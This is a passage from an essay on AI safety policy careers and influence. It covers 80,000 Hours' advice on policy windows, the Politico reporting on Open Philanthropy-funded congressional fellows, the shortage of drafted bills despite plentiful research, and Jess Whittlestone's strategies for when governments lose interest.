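Career advice has since been partly updated. 80,000 Hours now tells readers to prepare for "policy windows", periods when a crisis or discovery suddenly makes action possible. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, but took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the US Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer. 80,000 Hours advises readers who expect the key AI decisions within three to five years to focus on AI sooner, choose a short master's degree over a long doctorate or law degree, and consider fellowships or jobs in Congress that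 need only a bachelor's degree.

Three to five years from November 2025 is late 2028 to late 2030. If the AI Futures Project is right, following that advice would already take too long for some readers. Someone who began a two-year master's in autumn 2026 would finish in 2028, and a three-year law degree would take until 2029. A fellowship that started immediately would be one of the few ways to enter government before the end of 2027.

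80,000 Hours has also given up much of the civil service route that its 2019 article modelled. In its 2026 review of US government careers, it generally advises against starting in a junior civil service job, because it usually takes too long to become senior. Such jobs may still be worthwhile for people who already have experience elsewhere. 80,000 Hours also says it has recommended few jobs at the Defense Department because of the potential for harm, whereas Brundage had complained in 2017 that AI policy had too few national security experts.

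The shorter routes had worked for Buchanan and Leung even under the old plan. Their experience supports learning about AI early much more than it supports spending decades earning promotions first.

### Did one foundation have too much influence?

As more people from the network reached Washington, critics objected to how they got there. In October 2023, Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms. They also thought that strict licensing rules might protect leading labs, some of which had ties to the network, from smaller competitors.

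Two months later Politico reported that RAND, which Matheny ran and Open Philanthropy helped fund, had played a key role in Biden's AI order. RAND's reported role does not mean that Open Philanthropy wrote the order.

Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was independent and did not direct its fellows' work in government. Congress has also long relied on fellows paid by outside organisations, including the scientists on the programme that Brundage recommended. This precedent is a better answer to the charge that the arrangement was unusual than to the charge that it was one-sided. A foundation can affect policy without giving instructions if it mainly pays for people who already share its concerns.

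Still, the advice was meant to put such people in government, and elected politicians could ignore them, as Trump did when he revoked the order. The stronger complaint is that if an office's only AI adviser worries mostly about future catastrophes, people harmed by existing systems may get less attention. Paying for more advisers with other specialities would help without removing anyone.

The question has since come up in Brussels. MLex's *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* describes effective altruism as one of the movements competing to decide which risks AI governance should put first. The question is reasonable because Cambridge researchers sit on the Scientific Panel, but the panel can only advise.

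### Plenty of papers, few draft laws

In 2025 some people trying to influence Congress made almost the opposite complaint. They argued that the field had produced a lot of research but far too little advocacy, with at least three researchers for every advocate. They said this left good proposals with nobody to take them to politicians or turn them into legal text.

One example was the windfall clause, which GovAI proposed in 2020. A company would promise to share most of the profits if it built transformative AI. The proposal included possible profit brackets, but five years later nobody had drafted wording that a company could put in its charter.

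Drafting a bill can also reveal problems that research misses. When advocates wrote a model bill for an AI safety office, congressional staff kept asking which department would run it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology seemed an obvious choice, but it does not regulate companies and did not want to enforce AI safety rules. The drafters concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. Leung had found that Flynn's argument left out this drafting stage.

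Defenders of the field could point to several transparency bills already before Congress. American charities can also spend only limited amounts on lobbying, so donors cannot move all their research money into it. Advocacy groups have different funders and principles, so they struggle to agree on one bill. Flynn's old worry about promoting the wrong law still applies, though writing a bill is much easier to reverse than passing one.

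The critics quoted in Politico thought the network had too much influence, while these advocates thought its ideas had too little. Both could be right, because placing a fellow in a senator's office gives a movement access but doesn't give the senator a bill to introduce.

### When governments lose interest

Government interest in AI safety had fallen sharply by the Paris summit of 2025. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, who advises a British think tank on AI policy, proposed three ways to respond. People could try to persuade politicians or the public that AI safety matters, accept the current level of interest and promote policies that also serve other goals, or prepare detailed proposals for a time when interest returned. Whittlestone thought the field should do all three.

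For the second approach, she suggested using AI to develop vaccines against engineered diseases, building up governments' ability to monitor AI, and preparing for AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure. She insisted that the other benefits be real, since advocates who promote a safety policy under false pretences will lose trust. The 2026 testing order fits this approach. The administration rejected burdensome regulation but still wanted early access to powerful models because they could threaten computer security. But the arrangement covers the danger the administration cared about, and a model could pose a serious risk of loss of control without being especially good at cyberattacks.

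Her third approach resembles Richard Ngo's hope that governments would turn to existing ideas in a crisis. It works only if interest returns in time, and in this case it did. Less than two years after Vance's remark in Paris, his government was subpoenaing labs over safety incidents. People who had kept working through the quiet period could offer officials advice immediately, while a graduate who first noticed the subject in October 2026 would still have been applying for fellowships.
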